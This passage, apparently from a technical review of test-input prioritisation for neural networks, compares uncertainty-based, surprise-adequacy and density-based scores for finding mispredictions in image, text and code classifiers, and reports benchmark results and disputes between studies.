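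Across 14 combinations of dataset and network, the rankings averaged 0.909, against 0.883 for the Gini score. The gain was larger in the first 500 places, which matter most to a tester who can label only a few inputs. The averages there were 0.701 and 0.647. One of the two networks that judged film reviews accounted for a third of the gain over the whole ranking. Disagreement between checkpoints alone averaged 0.885, barely better than the Gini score, and most of the improvement came from how the method chooses checkpoints. The best results came from choosing among the last 90% of checkpoints instead of only the latest ones, which suggests that variety among the checkpoints may matter as much as neural collapse does.

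This method requires saved checkpoints, so it can't be used in most testing of other companies' models. Liu and colleagues also tried it on two small, old language models, using checkpoints from fine-tuning. They counted a continuation as a failure if it shared few words and word pairs with the original text. The method came first on one model and close to first on the other, but this is a weak test because a good continuation can differ from the original.

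The table compares the costs. The timings come from different computers and datasets, so only large differences mean much.

| Score | Runs of the network per input | Time to rank a pool | Also needed | Timed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, margin, entropy or Gini | 1 | Under 5 seconds for 10,000 inputs | Nothing | Chen and colleagues |
| Dropout with 50 passes | 50 | 19 minutes on average for 10,000 inputs | A network with dropout | Chen and colleagues |
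| PRIMA | One for every mutant | 32–71 minutes for 10,000–26,032 inputs | Labelled examples | Li and colleagues |
| Neural-collapse method | 30 | 5 seconds to 6 minutes, plus up to 5 minutes once per network | Saved checkpoints | Liu and colleagues |

Even an hour of computing may be small compared with the work of labelling. The stronger objection to compute-heavy methods is that they often find no more failures than methods that need less computing.

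### Why wrong answers can come with high confidence

The four simple scores work only if confidence, meaning the top probability, tends to be lower for mispredictions than for correct predictions. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true. A network can give the wrong class a much higher probability than the right one, and all four scores then rank the image low.

The usual explanation is poor calibration. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right on 90% of the images it classifies with 90% confidence. Many modern networks are overconfident and might be right on only 75% of those images. Chen and colleagues list the network's capacity and too little training data among the possible causes.

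An overconfident network can still rank images well. If it were right 80% of the time at a confidence of 0.95 and 60% of the time at 0.80, sorting by confidence would still put the riskier images first. The ranking can fail when the network is more overconfident on some kinds of image than on others. Suppose its confidence is 0.95 on 100 muddy images, of which it gets 60 right, and 0.80 on 100 clear images, of which it gets 85 right. Ranking by uncertainty puts the clear images first, so the first 100 labels reveal 15 failures instead of 40.

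This is why some corrections for overconfidence don't help prioritization. A common one divides all the raw scores by a fixed number before applying softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme. This can make average confidence match average accuracy, but it divides by the same number for muddy and clear images. The ranking doesn't change if there are only two classes. With more classes it can change, but the correction doesn't specifically move muddy images up.

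Even a perfectly calibrated network can have confident failures, meaning wrong outputs to which it assigns a high probability. If the road-sign network were perfectly calibrated and had a confidence of 0.99 on 8,000 images, it would misclassify about 80 of them. Confidence alone can't separate those 80 from the other 7,920, which is a serious limitation if any of the 80 are dangerous.

### Dropping noisy features

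Chen and colleagues propose FAST, a method designed to lower the network's confidence in wrong answers without much lowering its confidence in correct ones. They assume that some features inside the network contribute almost nothing to correct answers but can raise the probability of wrong ones. A feature here is the output of one neuron or, in a convolutional layer, of one filter that scans the image for a pattern.

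FAST does the preparation once for each network. For each class, it collects training images that the network classifies correctly with a confidence above 0.9. It then sets one feature at a time to zero and measures how far the average probability of the correct class falls. If this probability is normally 0.97 for stop signs, a feature whose removal lowers it to 0.60 is important for recognising them, while one whose removal lowers it only to 0.969 contributes very little. FAST lists the features that contribute least to each class, typically 3–10% of those in a layer near the end of the network.

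To rank a new image, FAST first runs the network to predict a class. It then sets the features on that class's list to zero, reruns the remaining layers and computes the Gini score or another uncertainty score from the new probabilities. For example, a feature that responds to red shop fronts may add little when the network classifies a real stop sign, but push it towards "stop" when the picture shows only a shop. Removing that feature would lower the network's confidence in the wrong answer and move the image up the ranking.

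In Chen and colleagues' experiments, FAST beat the Gini score for all eight image classifiers, on both clean and corrupted images. Average APFD rose from 83.0 to 85.4 on clean images and from 71.2 to 73.6 on corrupted ones. It rose by less than one point each for film reviews and spoken commands. With small labelling budgets, FAST found about 13.6% more failures than the simple scores. Ranking 10,000 images took about two minutes on average, mostly for preparation.

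Li and colleagues, who include Chen, mostly failed to reproduce this advantage in 2026 using the recommended settings. FAST scored below the Gini score in 14 of 18 conditions, including all six with unaltered data. The gap was widest for photographs in 100 classes, where FAST scored 80.6 and the Gini score 86.9 on the unaltered images. FAST's sensitivity to its settings may explain the result. Chen and colleagues had found that removing too many features lowers APFD sharply, that the best number to remove varies between networks, and that applying the method to early layers can make the ranking worse. Testers would have trouble finding the right settings for an unlabelled pool, because they can't compute APFD without labels.

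### Ambiguous images and unlearned ones

Uncertainty can come from the image as well as from the network. If a speed limit sign is so blurred that half of the annotators read it as 50 and the other half as 80, the best possible network would give each class a probability of 0.5, and the margin of zero would put the image at the top of the ranking. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. People can easily recognise a stop sign half hidden by a branch, but a network that has seen few such signs in training may not. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty.

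A misprediction on the blurred sign may not reveal a defect in the network. Even the best network has only an even chance of matching the company's label, whether that is 50 or 80, and retraining on that label won't teach it anything useful. If 100 of the company's 200 labels went on such images, about 50 would count as failures, compared with the 10 expected from a random selection, but those 50 would result more from the camera and the labels than from the network. Ambiguous images may also take more of the budget, because the company needs several annotators to discover that people disagree. A misprediction on the half-hidden stop sign, by contrast, shows that the network lacks something it could learn, and training on similar images could help to correct this.

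The simple scores can't distinguish the blurred sign from the stop sign, because both might produce probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. Measuring disagreement between versions of the network partly solves this. If every dropout pass gives the blurred sign probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the passes agree. If half of the passes give the stop sign 0.95 and 0.05 and the other half give it 0.05 and 0.95, the average is still 0.5 for each class, but the passes disagree strongly. Byun and colleagues used the entropy of the average, which is the same for both signs. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual passes from it gives zero for the blurred sign and about 0.49 for the stop sign.

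Real networks seldom separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly. Byun and colleagues didn't try to, reasoning that a network must be specifically built to predict both. Liu and colleagues expect predictions on ambiguous inputs to change between checkpoints too, so a high disagreement score doesn't prove that people would find an image easy. Low disagreement doesn't prove safety either, because all the versions learned from the same training data. If that data contained no half-hidden stop signs, they may all give the same wrong answer.

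Ambiguous inputs can still be worth labelling. In the TaxiNet experiment, one of the images with high uncertainty showed a runway intersection with no visible centre line. More training can't supply the missing line, but an aircraft still has to cross the intersection, and its designers may need to know that the system has no visible line to guide it there.

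## Ranking by distance from the training data

A neural network tends to be more reliable on inputs that resemble its training data, so testers can also rank inputs by how far they lie from that data. These methods compare activation traces, usually from a single layer, rather than pixels, because two photographs of one stop sign taken a metre apart can differ in almost every pixel. If an image's trace is unlike any from the training data, training never adjusted the later layers to handle such a trace, so the network's answer is more likely to be wrong. Testers therefore need the network's activations and usually its training data.

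### Three measures of surprise

The best-known scores of this kind come from *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018). An input's surprise is the difference between its activation trace and the traces of the training data. Kim, Feldt and Yoo criticised coverage because it only counts neurons. Boundary coverage, for example, records that a neuron's output is above its training range, but not by how much. They used the word "adequacy" because they thought a good test set should cover a wide range of surprise. They didn't want only the most surprising inputs, since these may be irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier.

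The likelihood version (LSA) estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new one. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve K on every training trace and averages the heights of these curves at the new trace. If a(x) is the activation trace of input x and there are n training inputs x₁ to x_n,

f(x) = (1/n) × (sum of K(a(x) − a(xᵢ)) over all training inputs)

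LSA(x) = −ln f(x)

LSA rises as the density falls. For a one-neuron layer with training outputs of 1, 2 and 3 and bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, a new output of 2 has an LSA of 1.22, and a new output of 6 has an LSA of 6.49.

LSA is slow because it compares each new trace with all the training traces. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, needed something faster for road images from Hyundai and introduced the Mahalanobis version (MDSA). It reduces the training traces to their mean μ and their covariance matrix S, which holds the covariance of every pair of neurons:

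MDSA(x) = √((a(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a(x) − μ))

MDSA measures how far a trace is from the mean, adjusted for how the neurons' outputs usually vary. Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so their outputs usually rise and fall together. A trace with both outputs 1 above their means has an MDSA of 1.03. If one output is 1 above its mean and the other 1 below, the MDSA is 4.47, although both traces are the same ordinary distance from the mean. On the road images, MDSA processed about 55,000 pixels per second and LSA 249, and the two ranked the images almost identically.

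MDSA assumes that the training traces form a single cluster. If they form two separate clusters, a trace halfway between them gets a low score even though no training input is near it. The usual remedy for classifiers is to compute LSA or MDSA separately for each class. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, also describe multimodal versions, which first divide the traces into clusters regardless of class. Kim and Yoo, in *Multimodal Surprise Adequacy Analysis of Inputs for Natural Language Processing DNN Models*, applied this idea to networks that process text.

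### The distance version and the predicted class

The distance version (DSA) works only for classifiers, because it uses the boundaries between classes. It takes three steps:

1. Find the training input of the predicted class whose trace is closest to that of the new input, and measure the distance between them.
2. Starting from that neighbour, find the closest training input of any other class, and measure that distance.
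3. Divide the first distance by the second.

Suppose the network classifies two new images as speed limits. The first is 2 units from the nearest speed limit in the training data, and that neighbour is 4 units from the nearest training image of another class, so the first image's DSA is 2/4 = 0.5. The second is 3 units from its neighbour, which is 1.5 units from another class, so its DSA is 3/1.5 = 2 and it ranks first. Dividing by the second distance raises the score when the neighbour is close to another class, where a small step could cross the boundary. An image just 1 unit from its neighbour would score 1/0.4 = 2.5 if that neighbour were 0.4 units from another class.

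Step 1 has to use the predicted class because nobody knows the true class at the time of ranking. The predicted class is also more informative. Suppose the network classifies a stop sign as a speed limit, and the image's trace lies 3 units from the nearest speed limit but 0.5 units from the nearest stop sign. The image looks unusual for a speed limit, which hints at the mistake. If the ranking used the true class instead, the image would look ordinary and the failure would rank lower. Researchers who test DSA on a labelled dataset must take care not to use the true class by accident, since the company with the unlabelled road signs wouldn't have it.

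### Sorting by surprise or by surprise coverage

The obvious way to rank the inputs is to sort them from most to least surprising. Some researchers instead use surprise coverage, which divides the range of surprise values into equal buckets, often 1,000, and counts a bucket as covered once an input falls into it. They then apply the same greedy additional ordering as with neuron coverage.

This discards much of the information in the scores. Each input covers at most one bucket, so the greedy method does not favour a very surprising input over an unsurprising one. After it has taken one input from every occupied bucket, all the rest are tied. As Weiss and Tonella note, an input whose surprise lies outside the chosen range covers no bucket, so the most surprising images could be among those tied inputs.

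Li and colleagues tested six surprise scores in 2026, ordering the inputs by surprise coverage. Every result was between 49 and 62 on an APFD scale where a random order gets about 50. These results are weak evidence against the surprise scores themselves, because converting good scores to coverage could have produced near-random orders.

### Early experiments

Kim, Feldt and Yoo tested LSA and DSA on a classifier of handwritten digits and another of small photographs (CIFAR-10). Both classifiers were less accurate on the more surprising of the ordinary test images, as the idea predicts. They also measured how well surprise separates ordinary images from adversarial ones made by five attack methods. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. With DSA computed from all neurons, AUC was 97–99%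 for the digits and 72–93% for the photographs.

High figures like these show how well surprise detects altered images, not how well it finds mispredictions. In a later study of the same kind, *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) point out that AUC here doesn't depend on whether the network classified an image correctly. They also tried more realistic changes to the digits, such as different contrast, and average AUC fell from 97% to 84% for DSA and from 92% to 78% for LSA.

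The results also depend heavily on the layer that supplies the traces. For one attack on the photographs, LSA had an AUC of 93% in an early layer and 59% in the last hidden layer. Byun and colleagues observed in 2019 that DSA gains more than LSA from deeper layers, but no general rule has proved reliable. In *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (2023), Kim, Feldt and Yoo extended their experiments to more networks, and the deepest layer gave the best detection in only 17 of 57 cases. Researchers can pick the best layer afterwards because they know which images are altered, but a tester with an unlabelled pool has to choose in advance.

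Results also depend on chance in training. Weiss and colleagues trained 100 networks of the same design on the same digits, and LSA's AUC for adversarial images ranged from 88% to 96%. DSA's AUC varied by about 2 percentage points.

### Cutting the cost

The original DSA program compared each new trace with every training trace one at a time and took over two minutes to score 10,000 digits on a desktop computer. Weiss and colleagues rewrote it to process many comparisons at once, which cut the time to 4 seconds without changing the scores. The faster version uses more memory. Weiss and Tonella calculate that with 60,000 training images and traces of 1,600 neurons, a fast configuration could need 98 gigabytes at its peak.

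Using only some of the training data saves time and memory. With a random third of the digits, DSA's AUC for adversarial images fell by less than one percent. In the 2023 experiments, scores based on 10% of the training data correlated closely with scores based on all of it and took about a fifth of the time. It is plausible that a sample works nearly as well, because a large training set contains many near-duplicates. But a sample may miss the few training images of a rare kind of sign, and a new image of that kind would then look more surprising than it should.

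Testers of another company's model may not have its training data. In *DANDI*, Kim and Yoo replace that data with images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The resulting surprise values had a rank correlation with those computed from the training data of 0.88 for CIFAR-10 and 0.85 for a much larger set of photographs.

### Ambiguity and atypicality

An input can be suspect because it resembles two classes about equally, or because it resembles nothing in the class that the network predicted. Li and colleagues call these properties ambiguity and atypicality. A sign whose trace lies midway between the 50 and 80 speed limits is ambiguous. A foreign speed limit sign of unfamiliar design may be atypical without being ambiguous, if it is far from the training speed limits but even further from everything else. DSA mixes the two, since it rises both when an image is far from its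 neighbour and when that neighbour is close to another class.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a standard toy dataset called two moons. The training data consists of points on a plane in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. Some test points come from the same crescents, and others are shifted away from them. A score based only on ambiguity is high along the boundary between the crescents but low far from it, even in regions with no training data, so it misses mistakes on the shifted points. A score based only on atypicality is high in those regions but too low near the boundary, where points from both classes lie close to training data. Combining the two gives low scores on the crescents and high scores both between and beyond them.

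Their method, DuFP, applies this to real networks. It takes the activations of the last hidden layer for every training input, scales each trace to a length of 1, and groups the traces by true class. (It can use true labels here because these are training inputs.) For a new input, it then measures the distance r to the k-th nearest trace in each class. A small r means that the class is dense around the new trace:

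density = η / (V × r^d)

Here d is the number of neurons in the layer, V is a constant that depends on d, and η is the share of each class that counts as neighbours. Larger classes get a proportionally larger k, which keeps the densities comparable. With the default settings and 6,000 training images in each of ten classes, k is about 7.

DuFP next computes the two scores. It uses the class that the network predicted and the strongest rival, which is the other class that the densities and class sizes make most probable:

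ambiguity = (n_rival / n_pred) × (r_pred / r_rival)^d

atypicality = V × r_pred^d / η

The n's are the numbers of training inputs in the two classes. Ambiguity is the probability of the rival divided by that of the predicted class, and it exceeds 1 if the neighbours make the rival more probable than the network's answer. Atypicality is one divided by the density of the predicted class, so it doesn't depend on the rival.

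Finally, DuFP takes the logarithm of each score, rescales it so that the values in the pool run from 0 to 1, and adds the two results with weights of 1 − λ for ambiguity and λ for atypicality. The default λ is 0.2, which gives ambiguity four times the weight of atypicality. If all classes are the same size, the rescaled scores depend only on the distances and not on d, V or η. The following example has four images and classes of equal size.

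| Image | r_pred | r_rival | Ambiguity (rescaled) | Atypicality (rescaled) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Image A comes first because it is equally close to both classes. Image C comes second, ahead of B, because it is three times as far from the training data of its predicted class, although B is more ambiguous. Image D comes last because it is close to its own class and far from the other.

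### How well the combination works

Li and colleagues tested DuFP on four image datasets and two text datasets, using one network for each. Each dataset had a clean pool, a corrupted pool (with noise, blur or typing errors, for example) and a pool in which half the inputs were adversarial. They compared DuFP's rankings with those of 22 other methods. DuFP had the highest APFD in 14 of the 18 cases and the second highest in the other four.

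DuFP's lead over the margin, one of the simple output-based scores, varied widely. The table shows this lead in points of APFD, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of clothing | 3.6 | 1.2 | 15.0 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| House numbers | 2.1 | 2.2 | 15.4 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| News articles | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
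| Encyclopaedia entries | 4.8 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The average lead was 2.3 points on clean data, 1.5 on corrupted data and 6.6 on adversarial data. The largest gains came from adversarial images on three small classifiers, where ranking by margin was hardly better than a random order. A company with only ordinary photographs from its own cars should expect a lead closer to those on clean and corrupted data.

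When Li and colleagues varied λ, APFD was usually highest at an intermediate value, which shows that both ambiguity and atypicality contribute, though ambiguity contributed most. For the photographs in 100 classes, they had to lower λ to 0.01 because each class had few training images relative to the number of neurons, which makes density hard to estimate. Atypicality has almost no influence at that value, and the gains were smallest on this dataset. Nearest-neighbour densities did best in every comparison with four alternatives, which included kernel density estimation, as used in LSA, and a single bell-shaped distribution, much as in MDSA.

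DuFP took under 40 seconds for each of the three small image datasets and 19 minutes for the encyclopaedia entries, where it had to search 560,000 training texts. It can't rank inputs for a network that outputs a steering angle or writes text, because both of its scores require a predicted class.

### DATIS and CertPri

Two earlier methods also use more than the class probabilities. *Distance-Aware Test Input Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes DATIS, which computes an uncertainty score from the distances between a test input and its nearest training inputs. This score mainly measures ambiguity. DATIS then removes inputs that are close to others already selected, since they may reveal the same fault. In the paper's own tests, on eight combinations of data and network, DATIS beat 15 other methods. A version without the removal step beat DuFP on clean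 encyclopaedia entries (95.7 against 95.6) but scored lower in the other 17 cases.

CertPri (Zheng, Chen and Jin, 2023) estimates the smallest change to an input that would raise the probability of the predicted class from p to p × (1 + ln(1 + p)), or to 1 if that value is above 1. For an image with a probability of 0.5, the target is 0.70. Zheng and colleagues found that misclassified images usually need smaller changes than correctly classified ones, so CertPri ranks the images that need the smallest changes first. They suggest that a misclassified image has features of several classes, so a slight change towards one of them is enough to raise that class's probability.

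CertPri is named for a certified lower bound on the size of this change, intended to protect the ranking against attackers who alter failing inputs to look harmless. The bound assumes a limit on how fast the network's output can change, which CertPri has to estimate. Even an exact bound would not show whether the prediction is wrong. Unlike DSA, DATIS and DuFP, CertPri also works for networks that output numbers. Li and colleagues could run it in nine of their 18 cases, and it scored below DuFP in all nine. On clean pools, it scored slightly higher than the margin did on house numbers (88.9 against 88.8) but lower on small photographs (72.7 against 77.2).

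### A new kind of input that the network handles correctly

Inputs far from the training data are reasonable to suspect, but the network handles many of them correctly. Suppose the road-sign network learned only from daytime images and the new pool includes 300 taken at dusk. The dusk images produce unusual traces because of their colour, yet the network misreads only 10 of them. A ranking by atypicality alone might use all 200 labels on these images and find about 7 failures, fewer than the 10 expected from a random selection.

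In 2023 experiments by Kim, Feldt and Yoo on a driving network, some of the altered images with high LSA and MDSA surprise scores weren't visibly very distorted. They had a brownish tinge, which was probably rare in the training data. These scores don't distinguish a harmless change of colour from a change that hides part of a sign.

Ambiguity helps here because it is low if the dusk images are much closer to their predicted class than to any other. At the default setting, atypicality can then add at most 0.2 to a combined score that goes up to 1. However, the same limit also lowers the ranking of atypical images that the network gets wrong. Labelling some of the dusk images may still be worthwhile, because a company that plans to drive at dusk needs to know that the network works then. This is a different goal from finding as many failures as possible.

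### A dangerous mistake close to the training data

The opposite case, where a dangerous failure ranks as safe, is more worrying. It could happen with the half-hidden stop sign that neuron coverage would also rank low. If the sign's trace lies among those of the training speed-limit signs, its distances could be the same as those of image D in the table above, which comes last. Its LSA, MDSA and DSA would also be low, so every method based on these distances would rank it among the safest images in the pool.

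This can happen because the network itself produces the traces. If its layers no longer distinguish the half-hidden stop sign from a speed limit sign, no distance measure between traces can recover the difference. Output-based scores are likely to fail on the same image. The class probabilities are computed directly from the last hidden layer, so a trace typical of speed limit signs normally leads to a confident prediction of a speed limit sign.

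Kim, Feldt and Yoo found an example of this in 2018. One of their five attacks, developed by Carlini and Wagner, alters an image very slightly. In the last hidden layer of the digit classifier, LSA had an AUC of only 38% for these images, so they tended to be less surprising than ordinary test images. LSA's AUC was above 99% in the three earlier layers, and DSA's was 99% even in the last layer. Only the combination of LSA and the last layer failed on these images, but a tester without labels could not have known to avoid it.

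Errors in the training data can hide failures in the same way. If annotators labelled a few half-hidden stop signs as speed limits, the network may have learned the mistake, and a new image of this kind will be close to training images that make the wrong answer look correct. Weiss and colleagues raised this problem for DSA, which is especially vulnerable because its first distance depends on a single training input. They tried leaving out the most surprising training images, expecting these to include most of the noise. DSA then detected altered digits slightly less well than it did with a random sample of the training data. This method would also do little for the stop signs, because the mislabelled images are no longer surprising once the network has learned the wrong label.

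## Which scores find the most mispredictions

Researchers who propose a new score usually find that it beats the older ones, so comparisons that test many scores under the same conditions are more informative. In most of these comparisons, the simple uncertainty scores do best. The main exception is a 2026 benchmark in which DSA, the surprise score based on distances to training inputs, came first by a wide margin.

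### Uncertainty and surprise in 2019

Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019), a different group from the Ma and colleagues who proposed boundary coverage, made one of the first direct comparisons in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*. They trained one classifier on small photographs (CIFAR-10) and another on pictures of clothing, and each classified 92–93% of its test images correctly. For every image they computed the top probability, three scores based on 50 dropout passes, and the surprise scores LSA and DSA. They measured how strongly each score correlated with whether the classifier was right.

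The top probability had a correlation of 0.44 on the photographs and 0.49 on the clothing. The dropout scores did about as well, at 0.43 to 0.48, but LSA and DSA were below 0.07.

Ma and colleagues call the correlations for uncertainty moderate, but there is a limit to how high they could be. They also report Kendall's correlation, which depends only on the order of the images. If a share q of the images are mispredictions and no scores are tied, even a perfect ranking reaches only √(2q(1 − q)), or 0.38 for the photographs. Ranking by the top probability reached 0.32, which implies a roughly 93% chance that a randomly chosen misprediction ranks above a randomly chosen correct prediction.

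Adding adversarial images raised the top probability's ordinary correlation on the photographs to about 0.87, but much of that increase seems to come from separating altered images from unaltered ones. To check this, Ma and colleagues attacked 100 images from each dataset and kept both the version that finally fooled the network and the version from the step before, which the network still classified correctly. None of the scores separated the two versions well.

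In a longer version of the paper from November 2019, Ma and colleagues tested five networks on three datasets. On unaltered images, uncertainty had a correlation of about 0.3 with mispredictions, three times that of surprise, and coverage had little or no correlation. They had designed some of the dropout scores, but the top probability, which they did not invent, was among the best scores.

### Simple scores on 400 networks

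Weiss and Tonella checked the finding by Feng and colleagues that the Gini score beats coverage. They compared 39 ranking methods on four datasets and trained 100 networks for each dataset, because chance in training can affect the results. For each network, they ranked the inputs in an ordinary test set and in a larger one that also contained corrupted inputs, such as blurred images or reviews with typing errors.

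They avoided adversarial images because an attack usually stops once a wrong class is slightly more probable than the right one. The top two probabilities are then close, which gives uncertainty scores an unfair advantage. Stronger attacks can put these scores at a disadvantage, as they did for the margin in Li and colleagues' experiments.

The table gives the average APFD, on a scale where a random order scores about 50. The first number in each cell is for ordinary inputs, and the second is for the set with corrupted inputs added.

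| Score | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 98.2 / 88.1 | 86.4 / 72.3 | 70.8 / 68.8 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
| Entropy | 98.2 / 87.3 | 86.0 / 72.5 | 71.0 / 69.0 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
| Gini | 98.2 / 87.8 | 86.4 / 72.4 | 70.9 / 68.9 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
| Dropout with 200 passes | 97.4 / 90.6 | 83.7 / 73.1 | – | 60.4 / 56.6 |
| DSA | 92.5 / 69.7 | 76.7 / 71.5 | 61.2 / 57.9 | 66.2 / 65.2 |
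| Neuron coverage (additional ordering) | 43.8 / 48.7 | 42.5 / 45.8 | 48.9 / 46.7 | 26.6 / 30.8 |

The Gini score, the top probability and entropy all beat coverage, and Weiss and Tonella found no statistically significant difference among the three. Dropout did a little better on the corrupted images but much worse on the film reviews. DSA was the best of the surprise scores but was behind the Gini score in all eight columns of results, by 0.9 to 18.1 points. Scores on CIFAR-10 were lower partly because the maximum was lower. Those networks were right only 69% of the time, so a perfect ranking would score about 85.

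Neuron coverage scored only 26.6 on the ordinary film reviews, far below a random order. Reversing that ranking would give 73.4, almost the same as the uncertainty scores. The network tended to misclassify reviews that activated few neurons, whereas ranking by coverage is based on the opposite assumption. This may be because reviews with no clear opinion activate few of the neurons that respond to praise or criticism.

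### From images to program code

Most of this evidence came from images. Asgari and colleagues tested whether it also holds for language models that classify program code. They used 17 publicly available models that other developers had fine-tuned for one of three tasks:

- Three models judged whether two pieces of Java code do the same thing (clone detection), with 415,416 pairs to choose from.
- Five models judged whether a piece of C code has a security vulnerability, with 2,732 examples.
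- Nine models looked for technical debt, meaning code that its own developers have described as needing improvement, with 1,255 examples.

The experiments combined seven scores (the four simple uncertainty scores, LSA, DSA and MDSA) with 12 strategies for choosing inputs, and included simple random sampling as a thirteenth for comparison. The strategies all draw inputs partly at random, instead of just taking the top of the ranking, so that the same labels can also be used to estimate accuracy. Asgari and colleagues repeated each experiment 30 times and published detailed results for a budget of 200 labels.

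The next table shows how many failures RHC sampling, one of the best strategies, found with each score. RHC sampling never picks an input twice and is more likely to pick inputs with higher scores.

| Score | Clones | Technical debt | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 83 | 102 | 92 |
| Margin | 92 | 102 | 94 |
| Entropy | 92 | 84 | 94 |
| Gini | 85 | 102 | 92 |
| DSA | 97 | 119 | 68 |
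| LSA | 71 | 106 | 78 |
| MDSA | 85 | 108 | 72 |
| No score (simple random sampling) | 41 | 80 | 77 |

The four uncertainty scores all rank two-class inputs in the same order, but the number of clone failures found with each ranged from 83 to 92 because RHC sampling uses the size of each score as well as its rank.

Two other strategies did slightly better on individual tasks. DeepEST, which adjusts the selection odds as it goes along, found 95 failures in vulnerability detection using the Gini score. MCUCB found 126 in the technical debt task using DSA. MCUCB divides the pool into groups by score and labels more inputs from groups where it has found failures or where the failure rate is still unclear.

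The gain over random sampling depends heavily on the base rate of mispredictions. The vulnerability models were wrong on 38% of the examples on average, so random sampling found 77 failures and the best method found only 24% more. One clone detector was wrong on only 1% of the pairs, so labelling 200 random pairs would find about two failures. RHC sampling with the top probability found similar numbers of failures for all three clone detectors, so it must have found around 80 for this one. DSA found more clone failures on average, but its results varied far more between models, with an interquartile range of 78 against 4 for the top probability.

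Asgari and colleagues also ranked the scores across all tasks and five budgets from 50 to 800. The margin and the top probability were best at finding failures, with DSA close behind and LSA and MDSA lower. DSA is a risky choice for a new task because its results varied between tasks. It was the best score on the technical debt task, but with RHC sampling it found fewer failures on the vulnerability task than random sampling.

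The choice of score made little difference to the computing time. The median time per 1,000 inputs was 142 seconds for running the models and collecting their outputs, 3 seconds for computing the surprise scores, and less than a hundredth of a second for computing the uncertainty scores.

### Estimating accuracy from the same labels

The strategies that found the most failures were among the worst at estimating accuracy, even though their estimates corrected for picking risky inputs more often. In clone detection, RHC sampling with the margin had a typical error of 11.1 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for simple random sampling.

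Two strategies, KCenterHT and D²Strat, gave the best estimates. Both divide the pool into groups that cover the whole range of scores, then sample each group at random. KCenterHT's typical errors were 1.9 to 2.3 points for clones. For vulnerabilities, they were 2.8 to 3.3 points, compared with 3.4 for random sampling. The error of a random sample shrinks with the square root of its size, so random sampling would need about 47% more labels to match KCenterHT's best vulnerability result. But neither strategy consistently found more failures than random sampling.

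A tester can sometimes find many failures and still get a fairly accurate estimate. When MCUCB found its 126 technical debt failures, its estimate was typically off by 4.0 points, only slightly more than the 3.4 for random sampling. Among the scores, LSA and MDSA gave the most accurate estimates overall.

Asgari and colleagues compare these results with *DeepSample*, a 2024 study of image classifiers. Uncertainty again worked best for finding failures, and DeepEST and RHC sampling were again among the best strategies. The findings on accuracy matched less closely, as simple random sampling was no longer among the best strategies and LSA and MDSA did better than DSA, which had led in *DeepSample*. All 17 models choose from fixed labels, so the results don't show how well the scores work when a model writes code.

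### The dispute over DSA

In the 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, DSA was in the top statistical group in 21 of 22 classification settings. It found 105 mispredictions with an average budget of 125 labels, compared with 59 for the Gini score. These results contradict those of Weiss and Tonella, who found that DSA consistently did worse than the Gini score, and those of Ma and colleagues, who found almost no correlation between DSA and mispredictions.

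Different datasets can't fully explain the contradiction, because Weiss and Tonella used the same collections of digits and film reviews as Zhang and colleagues, with and without corrupted inputs. When corrupted digits were included, DSA scored 18 APFD points lower than the Gini score in the first study but found 115 mispredictions to the Gini score's 77 in the second. However, the studies used different networks and different measures. APFD covers the whole ranking, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted mispredictions among the first 50 to 200 inputs, so DSA could be very good at the top of the ranking and poor further down.

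Surprise coverage can also make DSA look worse than it is. On ordinary digits, Weiss and Tonella got an APFD of 92.5 when they sorted the images by DSA, but only about 65 when they first converted the values to surprise coverage. The DSA results in the table above come from direct sorting, so this can't explain them.

The formula for DSA also varies. Ma and colleagues measured its second distance from the new input instead of from that input's nearest neighbour, but it is unclear whether this explains their near-zero correlations. The choice of layer could matter too, but Zhang and colleagues give such details only in their online code.

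The film review results are the strongest reason to check the implementation closely. With only two classes, a calibrated network should be wrong on about half of its least certain answers, and the four networks tested on ordinary reviews were wrong on 48–55% of the Gini score's picks. They were wrong on 93–99% of DSA's picks. If that result is right, a developer could improve the network without any labels by reversing its answers wherever DSA is highest. In a test with larger budgets, which averaged 750 reviews, the network was wrong on 610 of DSA's picks. Reversing all 750 answers would correct 610 and make the other 140 wrong, raising accuracy on the 25,000 reviews by almost 2 percentage points.

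This is possible, since an earlier layer might contain useful information that the final layers don't use, and DSA could pick it up. But the same pattern could appear if the calculation used the true class by mistake. Suppose the road-sign network classifies a stop sign as a speed limit. The image's trace is 0.5 units from the nearest speed limit in the training data and 3 units from the nearest stop sign, and each of these neighbours is 3 units from the nearest training image of another class. DSA is then 0.5/3 = 0.17 with the predicted class, which looks safe, but 3/3 = 1 with the true class, which moves the mistake up the ranking.

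In a late layer, the trace of a misread image usually lies near the class the network predicted, so using the true class would move many mispredictions towards the top of the ranking. It would lower the score of a misread stop sign only if the trace lay closer to other stop signs.

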